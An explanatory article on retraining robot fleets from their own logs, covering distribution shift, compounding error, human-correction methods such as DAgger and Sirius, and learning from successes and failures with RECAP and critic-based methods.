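# Retraining Robot Fleets on Their Own Operational Data: Spurious Correlations, Rare Failures and Data Diversity

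## The retraining loop and what "out of distribution" means

A robot fleet is a group of robots that run the same control software, or versions of it, and pool their data. In many newer fleets, the core of that software is a policy, a learned function that turns a robot's observations, and often a written instruction, into actions. Engineers train the policy on examples, and it tends to fail in conditions the examples don't cover, such as an unfamiliar kind of package or a camera that someone has knocked out of line. Robots encounter and record such conditions as they work. Engineers can use these records, the fleet's operational data, to train the next version of the policy. The robots then run that version and record more data.

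Retraining a robot fleet on more of its own logs may not reduce its errors, because the logs leave out much of what training would need. "Unfamiliar conditions" also covers several different problems, and more data helps with some much more than others.

### One round of retraining

Two hypothetical parcel depots, A and B, use robot arms with suction cups to lift packages one by one from a heap on a conveyor belt and set them on small wheeled robots, which carry them off for sorting. Amazon runs arms like these under the name Robin. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour et al., 2023) describes the system when it moved up to 5 million packages a day, and covers most of what happens in a round.

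The round begins when engineers deploy the current version to the arms at A and B. Each attempt at the task then produces an episode, a recorded sequence of observations and actions from start to end. Robin's record of a pick contains a color image and a depth image from a camera above the belt, the outcome, and details of the workcell such as the station and the type of arm and tool.

Next, someone has to select which logged picks to train on. Most picks succeed, so a random sample would be almost all successes. Li and colleagues deliberately drew extra failures. Failures made up 59,646 of their roughly 395,000 training picks, or 15%, compared with less than 6% of a set of similar picks kept for evaluation.

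The selected episodes also need labels. Robin's records already include the outcome of each pick. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), an experiment with up to 96 robots, operators marked each episode as a success or a failure. Occasionally the labels come from a database outside the log. The library robot in *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025) photographs bookshelves, and software labels the photographs using the library's catalog, without a human annotator.

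Training and testing follow. Amazon trained a model that estimates the chance that a proposed pick will succeed, which is a narrower task than learning a full policy. Conventional software then executes the best-ranked pick that the arm can reach without a collision. Amazon compared the learned ranking with the best hand-written ranking rule live across the fleet, with about 1.16 million picks per method. The hand-written rule led to 89,378 failed picks and the learned ranking to 72,789, about 19% fewer. A version that passes such a test goes out to A and B, and the next round begins.

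The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) puts the loop into symbols. If Dₖ is the training data accumulated by round k, and Bₖ is the batch that the robots have just collected, then

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ Curate(Bₖ).

The new training set is the old one plus the operational data that passes selection and quality checks. Engineers train a candidate policy on this set and accept it only if it outperforms the current policy when controlling robots under conditions kept out of training. Without "Curate", the formula describes the simplest scheme, appending every log to the training set.

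### What a policy can learn from a log

Many recent policies are vision-language-action models. Engineers build one by taking a model pretrained on images and text from the web and training it further to output robot actions (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). For a robot arm, the model takes one or more camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint readings as input, and usually outputs a short sequence of future actions.

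The basic training method is behavior cloning, which trains the policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded observation. *VLS* (2026), a paper on steering pretrained policies, defines the objective as finding the parameters θ that maximize the average of log π_θ(a | o, l) over the recorded actions a, observations o and instructions l. Suppose the log contains an arm moving left in front of a particular heap, and the policy gives this movement a probability of 0.2. Training raises that probability whether the package arrived or fell, because the formula has no term for the outcome. Cloning an unfiltered log therefore copies the mistakes along with the good picks.

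For that reason, the usual training data are demonstrations, episodes in which a person controls the robot to show how to do a task. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes training a pair of robot arms to tuck a bag of accessories into a package at a Siemens factory in Erlangen. The team gathered 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours in total. They worked in rounds, making the task harder each time and requiring 70% success before moving on. The final policy still fell short of their expectations. They would change how they taught recovery, among other things. An operator had steered the robot into a failed state and then out of it, but these staged failures may not match the ones the policy gets into by itself.

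An intervention avoids this mismatch because a person takes over from the policy in the middle of an episode, so the correction starts from a state that the policy reached through its own, often compounding, errors. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-robot fleet that pools interventions with episodes in which the robots worked alone.

If nobody intervened in a failed pick at depot B, the log contains the action that failed and a failure label, but not the action that would have worked. The label also doesn't show when the pick began to go wrong. *Learning from Fleet Experience* works around this by examining up to three seconds of observations shortly before the recorded end.

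The cause of a failure is often missing from the data too. Li and colleagues traced a sizable portion of Robin's failed picks to factors that none of the model's input features measured, such as degraded suction cups. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot finger that stops moving. An object may be blocking it, or it may have overheated, hit a current limit or lost communication. Telling these apart requires synchronized images, currents, temperatures and command records. The monograph therefore advises against retraining on every deviation, because the policy may learn to compensate for a machine that needs repair. In Erlangen, a large proportion of failures came from cameras with a poor view of the objects, and more episodes from the same cameras would presumably have had the same problem.

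### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

Conditions are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ from those represented in the training data, so the term is only clear once the training data is specified. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) allows the reference data to be either everything a policy was pretrained on or a narrower set used afterwards, and a task can be OOD relative to one but not the other. Even small differences can make a policy fail. In tests that Kadam and Parsa review, two widely used vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π₀, scored above 90% on a standard simulated benchmark but 0% when testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions.

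There is no agreed definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ideas that usually share the name.

Distributional shift is a difference between the population of situations the training data came from and the population encountered in use. Let x be the input, y the correct output, and p how often each occurs. Shifts differ in which part of the relationship between x and y changes.

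In a covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. The model meets a different mix of inputs, but the right response to each input does not change. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose vision model learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. To use invented numbers for the depots, suppose 2% of picks fail on boxes and 10% on soft bags. Depot A handles 80% boxes, so 3.6% of its picks fail. Depot B handles 80% bags, so 8.4% fail. The depots differ only in their mix of packages. A model that had learned both kinds of package well at A would still handle both well at B, but one that had learned bags badly, because A had few of them, would do much worse at B than at A.

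In a label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. The paper's example is a pedestrian detector that moves to a country with more pedestrians. Pedestrians look the same there, but an unclear image is more likely to show one. Suppose a certain blur is ten times as likely when a person is present as when nobody is. The blur is a person about 9% of the time if people appear in 1% of images, and about 53% of the time if they appear in 10%. A detector tuned to the first country will dismiss blurs it should flag in the second.

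Concept shift is a change in the underlying process, so that the same input now calls for a different output. On the drone, slowly degrading actuators can make a learned model of its motion dangerously inaccurate. At the depots, the equivalent would be wear in the suction cups, so that a pick that held in January drops an identical package in June. The old logs are then wrong, not just incomplete. Combining the January and June data gives the training set contradictory outputs for the same input, unless the log also records the state of the cups.

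The other idea, which Sinha and colleagues call functional uncertainty, concerns when and where a particular model's predictions on individual inputs deserve confidence. This depends on what the predictions are used for. The drone may crash if its detector misses a nearby tree, but missing an unfamiliar bird far away matters little.

A model can perform badly on an input even when there is no distribution shift. Suppose one in every 200,000 packages is a tube with a loose plastic sleeve, and this rate is the same at both depots, this year and next. A random training sample of 400,000 picks will contain about two of these tubes, with a 14% chance of containing none. A fleet that moves 5 million packages a day will handle about 25 of them daily. The robots may drop the tube every time, even though the training and deployment data follow the same distribution.

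*VLA-Scope* (2026), a monitoring method built around OpenVLA, applies this distinction. Its classifiers judge whether the starting scene departs from the reference conditions, and in which of seven predefined ways, while a separate predictor estimates the risk that the attempt will fail. Separating the two seems right, because a new tablecloth may be plainly OOD in the first sense without making failure more likely. An engineer who selected training data by novelty alone would collect many examples of such harmless changes.

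### Three timescales and a warning

Sinha and colleagues sort the open problems in handling OOD conditions by timescale. The shortest is a single decision. The robot must act immediately, so it needs a monitor that flags an unreliable prediction before it does damage, and a safe fallback. The next is an episode, during which inputs are correlated. Engineers train a car's perception model on shuffled images from many trips in all weathers, but it may rain throughout any one trip, and the model's errors will then repeat. The longest is the data lifecycle, in which engineers deploy robots, evaluate them, improve them and deploy them again.

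Retraining on operational data is part of the system's lifecycle, so it can't help with the package now slipping off the suction cups at depot B. It can help only with packages that arrive after the next version is deployed, and by then conditions may have changed again. Wang and colleagues write that deployment "is not a fixed test distribution", since the same robots go on to new places, objects and users.

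Sinha and colleagues ask two questions about the lifecycle. The first is how data collected during operation, across diverse tasks and contexts, can make learned models more robust. The second is how engineers should choose which of that data to use, because a fleet records more than anyone can store or label.

They think retraining on new data can help, both by reducing a model's uncertainty and by bringing the training data closer to the conditions of use. But they warn that simply adding operational data to the training set may not keep a model from learning spurious correlations, which are links in the data between an action and something that does not determine the right action. Adding the data this way may also not improve performance on extremely rare failures.

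The paper argues this without running an experiment, but its reasoning can be reconstructed. If pans nearly always appear in kitchens, a model may learn to recognize pans by the kitchen behind them and miss a pan on a sofa. Logs from more kitchens only strengthen the link. Appending more logs also leaves rare cases just as rare. If the log doubles in size, the sleeved tube is still one package in 200,000. Sinha and colleagues instead recommend making the data more diverse and using the fact that episodes fall into natural groups, since each comes from a known task, place or period.

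Amazon's results lend their argument some early support. Li and colleagues scored each model by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful pick above a randomly chosen failed one, where 0.5 is chance. Replacing an older training set of about 230,000 picks with a newer one of about 395,000 raised the score from 0.725 to 0.755 on picks near the center of a package. The newer set was also larger, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from fresher data. On picks at random points across the package, the score barely changed, going from 0.807 to 0.802. The team then replaced about 41,000 of the newer picks with picks at random points, keeping the set the same size, and the score on random-point picks rose to 0.848.

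This result concerns coverage and doesn't address spurious correlations or one-in-200,000 failures. The added picks also resembled the test on which they improved performance. But ordinary logging would have supplied few such picks, however long it ran, because the arms' existing rules kept sending the suction cups to the middle of the package.

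## How human corrections reduce errors in unfamiliar states

Operational data can close two gaps between training and use. The first arises when a small mistake by the policy carries the robot into a state that no demonstration covered, where it is more likely to make another mistake. This can happen even at the depot where engineers recorded the demonstrations, with the same packages and lighting. The second arises when the site's packages, lighting or layout differ from those in the training data.

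### How mistakes compound

Suppose an arm at depot A learned by behavior cloning from skilled operators. They nearly always lowered the suction cups squarely onto a package, so their demonstrations contain almost no boxes that the arm has knocked over. The trained policy lowers the cups slightly off-center and tips a box onto its edge. It then receives an image unlike those it trained on, so its next action is less reliable and may lead to an even less familiar image, a process called compounding error.

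Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad it can get. Let T be the number of steps in an episode, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action, measured on the states that the expert visits. If J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π\*) the expert's, then

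J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the T opportunities to make a first mistake, and the other from the up to T steps that mistake can spoil. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10. If each bad step adds at most 1 to the loss, a policy that matches the expert 99.9% of the time on the expert's own states may therefore have an average loss of up to 10 per episode. If a policy never recovers from its first mistake, and every step from then on adds 1, the average loss is about 4.9, roughly half the bound, compared with 0.1 if mistakes never led to further mistakes.

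### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects the expert's actions in the states that the policy reaches, in rounds:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy attempts the task, mistakes included. In some versions the expert's action replaces the policy's at random steps, less often in each round. In the simplest version the policy has sole control from the second round on.
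3. For every state that comes up, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there.
4. Engineers add these pairs of states and actions to all the earlier data.
5. They train the next policy on the whole set and return to step 2. At the end they keep the policy that performs best in validation.

DAgger differs from simply appending logs in its third step, where the expert supplies the actions for the states the robot reached. At depot A, the new data would pair the tipped box with the movement that rights it.

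For a policy π̂ trained this way, the bound becomes

J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε_N + O(1).

Here ε_N is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve on the states visited over all N rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. The last term does not grow with T. With u = 1, T = 100 and ε_N = 0.001, the main term is 0.1, compared with 10 for behavior cloning.

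That comparison slightly favors DAgger. The two error rates cover different states, and ε_N includes the unfamiliar ones, so it is likely to be the higher of the two. If ε_N were 0.01, the main term would be 1. The constant could also be larger than 0.1.

The result assumes above all that an expert can label any state the policy visits. The expert must also be able to recover from the policy's mistakes. If the package has fallen off the belt and broken, u may be as large as T, and the advantage over cloning disappears. Some policy of the chosen type must also be able to imitate the expert well on the visited states. Finally, the proof by Ross and colleagues requires many rounds. With only a few episodes per round, the number of rounds required grows with u²T², which is roughly 10,000 for u = 1 and T = 100, ignoring constant factors. Robot projects usually run only a few rounds. *Physical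 AI* also cautions that the bounds do not guarantee performance on finite data. The bounds explain why corrections help but can't predict how much a third round at depot A will achieve.

The original DAgger experiments showed the effect, though in video games. In a kart-racing game, a person demonstrated the steering, and each round added about one lap of data. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps because the laps were alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. The kart trained with DAgger almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after fifteen.

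In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player got stuck whenever it was right up against one. The player trained with DAgger learned to get free because its training data included situations where it had gotten stuck.

Programmed experts still make the full algorithm practical in simulation. In *DreamVLA* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy learns from images, joint readings and an instruction, while the expert that labels its states can also read the exact position of everything in the simulator. No such expert is available for a heap of real packages.

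### When people take over only some of the time

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why people are poor at step 3. If the robot never carries out the person's action, the person steers without seeing any effect. If control switches at random between the person and the robot, the controls seem to lag, and people tend to overcorrect. The labels then no longer show what the expert would do when properly in charge.

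In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the policy and takes over when they judge that it has entered an unsafe state. They keep full control until the situation is safe again. Only the actions from these interventions go into the training set.

Kelly and colleagues tested the idea on driving past parked cars. All the methods began with a policy cloned from 10,000 expert actions, then gathered about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In a short test with a real car and simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues consider these results encouraging, but no more than that, because the test was so small. In more extensive simulated tests, HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily. DAgger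 became erratic in later rounds, possibly because the drivers had less control by then and their labels got worse.

Most states now have no expert label, so the DAgger theorem no longer applies as it stands. The method needs somebody who notices danger quickly, and Kelly and colleagues consider it unsuitable where nobody can. An operator may also react to something the robot's cameras don't show, which causes a separate problem for training.

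### The seconds before a takeover

People supervising a robot take over only after it has started to go wrong. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) observed an average delay of about two seconds, or roughly 15 robot actions. Plain behavior cloning would train the next policy to repeat the mistaken actions recorded during that delay.

Their system, Sirius, therefore sorts every recorded step into one of four classes: demonstrations, ordinary robot actions, interventions, and the 15 steps before each intervention. A step of class c gets the weight

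w(c) = P\*(c) / P(c),

where P(c) is the share of that class in the log and P\*(c) is the share it should have in training. Sirius gives interventions half of the training and the steps before them nothing. Demonstrations keep their natural share, and ordinary robot actions fill the rest.

In a hypothetical log, 15% of steps are demonstrations, 70% are ordinary robot actions, 10% are interventions and 5% come just before an intervention. Making interventions half of the training gives them a weight of 0.5 / 0.10 = 5. Demonstrations keep a weight of 1, and the steps just before an intervention get 0. Ordinary robot actions make up the remaining 35% of the training, so their weight is 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5, and each intervention step counts as much as ten of them.

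Over three rounds on two simulated and two real assembly and packing tasks, Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher than the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on real robots. The policy got worse when they removed the special treatment of any one class, or when they raised or lowered the share of interventions from one half. With too low a share, the policy makes little use of the corrections, and too high a share, they suggest, reduces the variety of the training data. Corrections were also the data most worth storing. When the team capped the log at 500 episodes, about 15% of the total in one task, and discarded those with the fewest interventions first, the policy did at least as well as with all the data. But each task had only one human operator, so another person's habits might call for different settings.

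*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a policy trained on a mistake followed by its repair may treat the mistake as a necessary first step. The method therefore cuts out the repair and stores it as a separate episode that begins in the bad state. Since the policy sees only the current observation, this seems to have much the same effect as giving the mistake zero weight, as Sirius does. A second stage of training brings back the whole episodes, with the mistake labelled as bad and the repair as good. With both stages, average success under deliberate disturbances rose from 20% to 75%, though the method also learns from failed episodes, so the cut can't explain the whole gain.

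Another approach is to go back to a point before the mistake. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), the system keeps the last five seconds of the robot's movement in memory, and the operator picks a point in that window from which to correct. Control of the robot hand shifts to the operator over two seconds, during which the robot follows a blend of the old policy's and the operator's commands. The system records only the operator's command, so the policy isn't retrained on its own part of the blend.

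*BEE* (2026) reports that people correct a robot consistently in some dimensions of its movement and erratically in others. Someone guiding a plug into a socket might always line it up the same way but approach from a different height each time. BEE learns to predict both the correction and its consistency. It keeps the policy close to the human's corrections in dimensions where they are consistent, and uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to find the action in the others. On three real tasks and one simulated task, it reached an average success rate of 91.2%, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement learning methods with the same amount of data collected online.

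### Mixing corrections with older data

Collecting corrections can take little time. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) describes teaching a two-armed robot to fold a cardboard box and close its lid. After fine-tuning on ten hours of demonstrations, all recorded under strict rules about how to fold, the policy reached only 24%. It seemed to have learned the overall task but could not make the small adjustments it required. The team therefore ran rounds of 1 to 1.5 hours in which an operator took over when the policy struggled and finished the box. The share of intervention data fell from about 30% in the first round to 15% in the second.

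In each round, the team drew 80% of the training data from earlier rounds, 10% from the new interventions and 10% from the rest of the new episodes. If interventions make up 30% of the new recordings, each corrected step gets about 2.3 times the weight of any other new step. If they make up 15%, it gets about 5.7 times the weight.

Training on the new interventions without the rest of their episodes produced a worse policy, even though the corrections themselves were right. This was partly because the robot happened to be inside a cage for the original demonstrations but not for the interventions. A policy could distinguish the two sources by their backgrounds, and presumably learn to make recovery movements whenever no cage was visible. Including the ordinary parts of the new episodes weakens that false cue, because they show normal folding without a cage.

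Studies commonly find that the share of interventions falls as retraining continues. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), people occasionally steer a policy instead of taking full control, and the successful episodes are added to the training data. Over successive rounds on three real tasks, success rose while the amount of steering fell or stayed about the same. One of the tasks, pushing a ball, used a layout absent from the original training data, so the corrections addressed both the policy's mistakes and a change of scene.

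*DeMaVLA* (2026), which applies HG-DAgger to folding clothes, proposes the intervention rate as a practical sign of whether a policy needs more corrections. But the rate also depends on the operator, who will intervene less when tired or after coming to trust the policy.

### Deciding when to ask for help

Sirius needs a person to watch the robot constantly. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor, Sirius-Fleet, which alerts a person when a robot needs attention.

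Its central component is a world model, a network that the team pretrained on robot videos to predict what the cameras will show next. As a robot works, the world model generates 20 possible continuations, and two monitors check them. One is a classifier that estimates the risk of failure. Its examples of impending failure are the moments just before earlier takeovers, which Sirius excludes from the policy's training. The other monitor checks for OOD scenes by grouping scenes from earlier data into clusters and measuring how far the predicted scenes lie from the nearest cluster. With a 90th-percentile threshold, for example, it raises an alarm if they lie farther out than 90% of the reference scenes.

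When the monitors predict trouble, the system alerts a person, who watches and takes over if necessary. The system loosens the distance threshold for tasks in which people rarely intervene and tightens it for tasks in which they often do. With a fixed threshold, it would keep alerting people even after a robot had become good at a task.

The team tested the system on ten real and twelve simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks. In the first round there were no monitors yet, so people supervised everything. The success rates were as follows:

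| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots, policy alone | 25.0% | 52.5% | 71.5% |
| Real robots, with human help | – | 92.5% | 96.3% |
| Simulation, policy alone | 27.2% | 35.6% | 40.3% |
| Simulation, with human help | – | 94.8% | 95.8% |

The real robots improved greatly, but in simulation more than half of the final success still depended on people. Liu and colleagues also report a score that divides the success rate by one plus the share of human effort. Solving for that share shows that the real robots needed a person's attention for all of the first round, about 37% of the second and 24% of the third.

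On five simulated tasks, the team compared the monitors' alarms with the moments at which a supervising person had stepped in. The agreement was 99% for placing a mug in a coffee machine but only 45% for turning off a faucet. Using both monitors together worked better than using either alone on all five tasks. The experiments involved five operators, one model of robot arm, and tasks slow enough for a person to step in. A robot that handles fast-moving packages might drop one before anybody responded.

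### When the site differs from the training data

Scanford, the library robot in *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels*, is a clear case of a gap between training data and deployment that comes from the site. The shelves look unlike the images its model was trained on. Its mistakes barely compound, since misreading one book doesn't make the next photograph harder to read.

Scanford worked in an East Asia library for four hours a day on ten days over two weeks. It rolled along the aisles and photographed 2,103 shelves, and a vision-language model (which takes images and text and produces text) listed the books' titles and call numbers. The librarians estimated that this saved them 18.7 hours. Many of the books were in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, with faded, damaged or partly hidden labels, and web data contain few images of such books.

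The retraining labels combined two imperfect sources, the catalog and the model's readings of shelf images. The catalog lists which books belong in a section and in what order, but some may be on loan or stored elsewhere. The model's readings cover the books actually on the shelf but are often wrong. The software gave the model the catalog's list of candidates, prompted it to name the books from left to right, and checked the output against the catalog. An image passed if the names matched catalog entries closely enough and neighboring books were in a plausible order. Of 8,232 labeled images, 5,019 (61%) passed.

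Fine-tuning on these images raised accuracy at identifying books from about 32% to 71.8%. Although the images came from one library, fine-tuning on them also improved the reading of text elsewhere. On difficult images from two public tests, with blurred, curved or partly hidden writing, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 46.6% in English and from 30.8% to 38.0% in Chinese.

The library test used only 71 hand-labeled images from ten shelves, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a gain of almost 40 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the gain came from the first 1.5 hours of data, about 1,352 images, after which accuracy leveled off. This may be partly because the software keeps an image only if the model already reads it well enough to match the catalog. The 39% of images it discarded probably include many of the hardest shelves, so more scanning would add more labels that the model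 can nearly read but few that it cannot read at all.

People also helped Scanford by stepping in 26 times, for less than five minutes each, to put the robot back in the middle of the aisle. The labels did not come from these interventions. Twelve of them happened on one day, when the shelves were much shorter than usual. The team suspects that the shorter shelves made the robot's position readings noisier.

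### Where the correct answers come from

In all of these systems, an operator, a planning program or a library catalog outside the policy supplies or checks the correct answer.

Few robot tasks have a reference list of correct answers like a library catalog. No such list gives the right way to grasp each package at depot B, so the answer usually has to come from a person, and the number of people does not grow with the number of robots. If each robot needs attention 24% of the time, as in the last round of Sirius-Fleet, one person can cover about four robots, provided that they never need help at the same moment. A fleet of 1,000 would need at least 240 people on duty. For the same staff to supervise ten times as many robots, each robot must need help one-tenth as often, and the remaining corrections will be for rarer and probably harder cases.

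*Agentic-Teacher* (2026) also argues that human corrections are too costly to scale across tasks and environments, and uses AI agents to produce the corrective data instead. The method trains on the policy's successful episodes and on demonstrations from repair programs that have proved reliable, so it still needs a way to tell good corrections from bad ones.

Judging whether an attempt succeeded is often much easier than showing what the robot should have done. An operator can mark an episode as a success or a failure in moments, as operators did in the 96-robot experiment. *Physical AI* recommends also learning from rewards when expert actions are hard to obtain but outcomes are easy to verify.

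## How robots learn from recorded successes and failures

A failed episode doesn't show what would have worked, but a fleet's log also contains attempts that began similarly and turned out better. Comparing failures with successes can show which actions tend to work.

In one failed pick at depot B, the arm reaches for a soft bag and, after two seconds, grips it near a corner. It lifts the bag and swings toward the waiting robot. After 4.5 seconds the bag peels off the suction cups and falls, and the recording ends half a second later with a failure label. Behavior cloning on this episode would teach the next policy to grip bags by the corner. Discarding the episode would avoid that, but would also lose the evidence against corner grips.

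### Labeling actions as better or worse than expected

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, the method the company Physical Intelligence used to train a vision-language-action model called π\*0.6. RECAP keeps failed episodes in the training set and labels their actions as good or bad.

The method first needs a value function, a network that estimates from the current images and instruction how well the rest of the episode will go. Each step subtracts 1 point from the score, and a failure at the end subtracts a large extra penalty. The network learns to predict the remaining score from episodes whose outcomes people have labeled. A value of −300 might mean that success is nearly certain but 300 steps away, or that the episode will end sooner but with some risk of failure.

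The advantage of an action is the difference between how things went and how the value function expected them to go. If r is the score for a step, V the value and o the observation, then

A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ).

When training on a particular task, RECAP computes the advantage over n = 50 steps, or one second. Suppose V is −300 as the cups reach the bag, and −700 a second later, when they hold it by the corner. The advantage is −50 − 700 + 300 = −450. A grip at the center that raised V from −300 to −200 would have an advantage of −50 − 200 + 300 = +50. The reach before the grip might raise V from −350 to −300, for an advantage of 0. The failure label covers the whole episode, but the corner grip gets a much lower advantage than the reach.

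This works only if the log contains other corner grips that ended in failure. Otherwise V stays high until the bag starts to slip, and the method attributes the failure to the swing rather than the grip.

RECAP then reduces the advantage to a yes-or-no label. Actions above a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive", and the others get "Advantage: negative". Amin and colleagues set the threshold separately for each task, generally so that about 40% of the data from the robots' latest attempts counts as positive. The policy learns by behavior cloning from all the data, good and bad, with this text as an extra input. When the policy controls a robot, its input normally includes the positive text.

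Suppose that for such a bag, 60% of the recorded grips are at the corner and 40% at the center, and that 20% of the corner grips and 70% of the center grips are labeled positive. A policy trained by plain cloning would grip the center 40% of the time. Center grips make up 0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 70% of the positive examples, so a policy conditioned on "positive" would grip the center 70% of the time.

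With unlimited data, cloning only the positive actions would give the same 70%. But real data is limited, and Amin and colleagues object that such methods discard or heavily downweight much of it. Their approach still uses the bad actions to help train the network, but it can't easily find a grip that nobody has recorded. New solutions come mainly from randomness in the policy's own actions and from people.

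If an operator had taken over after the corner grip, put the bag down and gripped it again, RECAP would have labeled all of the operator's actions positive, whatever the value function estimated. The autonomous part of the episode would have kept its calculated labels. The rule assumes that operators always correct well. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts intervene with uneven quality, and that robots don't learn finer points such as overall speed from interventions. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes.

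Tests of RECAP covered folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On espresso and the most varied laundry task, training on the robots' experience more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Training for T-shirts and shorts used only autonomous episodes, 300 in each of two rounds. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and successes per hour rose by 50% over the two rounds. Two other ways of using the same data, one that gives better actions more weight and one based on a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did much worse.

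Boxes were harder. Each round added 600 autonomous episodes and 360 with interventions. Successes per hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

RECAP can also target a single failure mode. The starting policy often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down, but after two rounds of RECAP the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues present this as learning without interventions, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the robot learned by itself.

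### Scoring actions the robot could have taken

Wang and colleagues use failures to train a critic, a network that scores any action in any situation by how likely it is to lead to success. The critic can then show how to change an action to raise its score. At depot B, it might give a higher score to placing the suction cups a few centimeters closer to the middle of the bag, even if no recorded pick used exactly that position.

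A success counts as 1 and everything else as 0, with a small discount for every step of delay. A success five minutes away is worth about 0.41, so the critic also favors speed. It scores one second of movement at a time, and its training target is

y = r + γ³⁰ q(s′),

where r is the reward during that second, γ = 0.9999 is the discount per step, and q(s′) is the value of the situation s′ at the end of it. That value draws on everything the log contains about similar situations. The dropped bag's episode ended in failure, but in other episodes the arm may have recovered from a corner grip. The critic can combine the first part of one episode with the second part of another.

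The value of q(s′) depends on which actions we assume the robot will take next. Suppose the arm has just gripped the bag by the corner. In 70% of similar recorded situations, it swung away quickly, which the critic scores at 0.1. In the other 30%, it put the bag down and gripped it again, which scores 0.9. The average, 0.34, is the expected score if the robot keeps choosing as the recorded robots did. But the next policy can learn to regrip, so 0.34 understates the score it could achieve. Taking the highest score over all possible actions could produce too high a value, because the critic may badly overrate actions that no robot has tried.

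Wang and colleagues therefore learn the whole distribution of scores over the recorded actions and take a quantile of it. The 0.8 quantile, for example, is the lowest score that at least 80% of the recorded actions do not exceed. An average, they argue, would blur together common failures and rare but repeatable successes. The quantile is more cautious when the distribution is more spread out:

τ = τ₀ − 0.3H,

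where H runs from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for a completely even spread. The starting level τ₀ is 0.6 while the system trains on old data and 0.9 once the robots are practicing. In the example, τ comes to about 0.57 on old data, which gives q(s′) = 0.1, and about 0.87 during practice, which gives 0.9. The same recorded actions can thus produce a pessimistic target or an optimistic one.

The next task is to change the policy. It generates a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in several steps. Sending the critic's feedback back through all of these steps is expensive and unstable. Wang and colleagues instead keep a frozen copy of the policy that they trained on demonstrations. The copy generates a movement, and the critic's feedback on it becomes a separate correction for each refinement step. The current policy learns to apply these corrections. In the ideal case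 this leads to

π\*(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

where π_β is the frozen policy, Q is the critic's score and λ sets how closely the new policy stays to the frozen one. An action that the frozen policy would almost never take therefore remains unlikely unless its score is much higher.

Training began with 652.5 hours of old data, about 35% of it failures. People had produced most of the failures on purpose, in 188 hours of exploring how the tasks could go wrong. Sixteen two-armed robots then practiced eight tasks for four hours, with people intervening when necessary. Four tasks involved restocking groceries, and the other four, such as brewing tea and packing shoes, took three to five minutes each. A single policy learned all eight. Average scores were as follows:

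| Training method | All eight tasks | Four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| New method, old data only | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| New method, with practice | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The 0.95 that Wang and colleagues call a 95% success rate combines two measures. In the grocery tasks, each attempt either succeeded or failed. In the long tasks, evaluators scored each step and gave half credit for steps with minor flaws or a single retry. A robot that completes seven of eight steps therefore scores 0.875 even if it doesn't deliver the drink to the customer.

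The comparison with other methods isn't entirely even either. The RECAP version practiced for two rounds, or about 120 robot-hours, compared with 60 for the new method, but it didn't train on the 316 hours of older attempts and deliberate failures.

Learning a distribution seems to help. When the team replaced the distribution with a single optimistic value estimate, the average score after practice fell from 0.95 to 0.88. On old data alone, the distribution with a fixed quantile scored 0.84, the same as the single-value method, and adjusting the quantile raised this to 0.88. At that stage, the benefit seems to come from adjusting the optimism to the uncertainty.

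### Using failures to find useful successes

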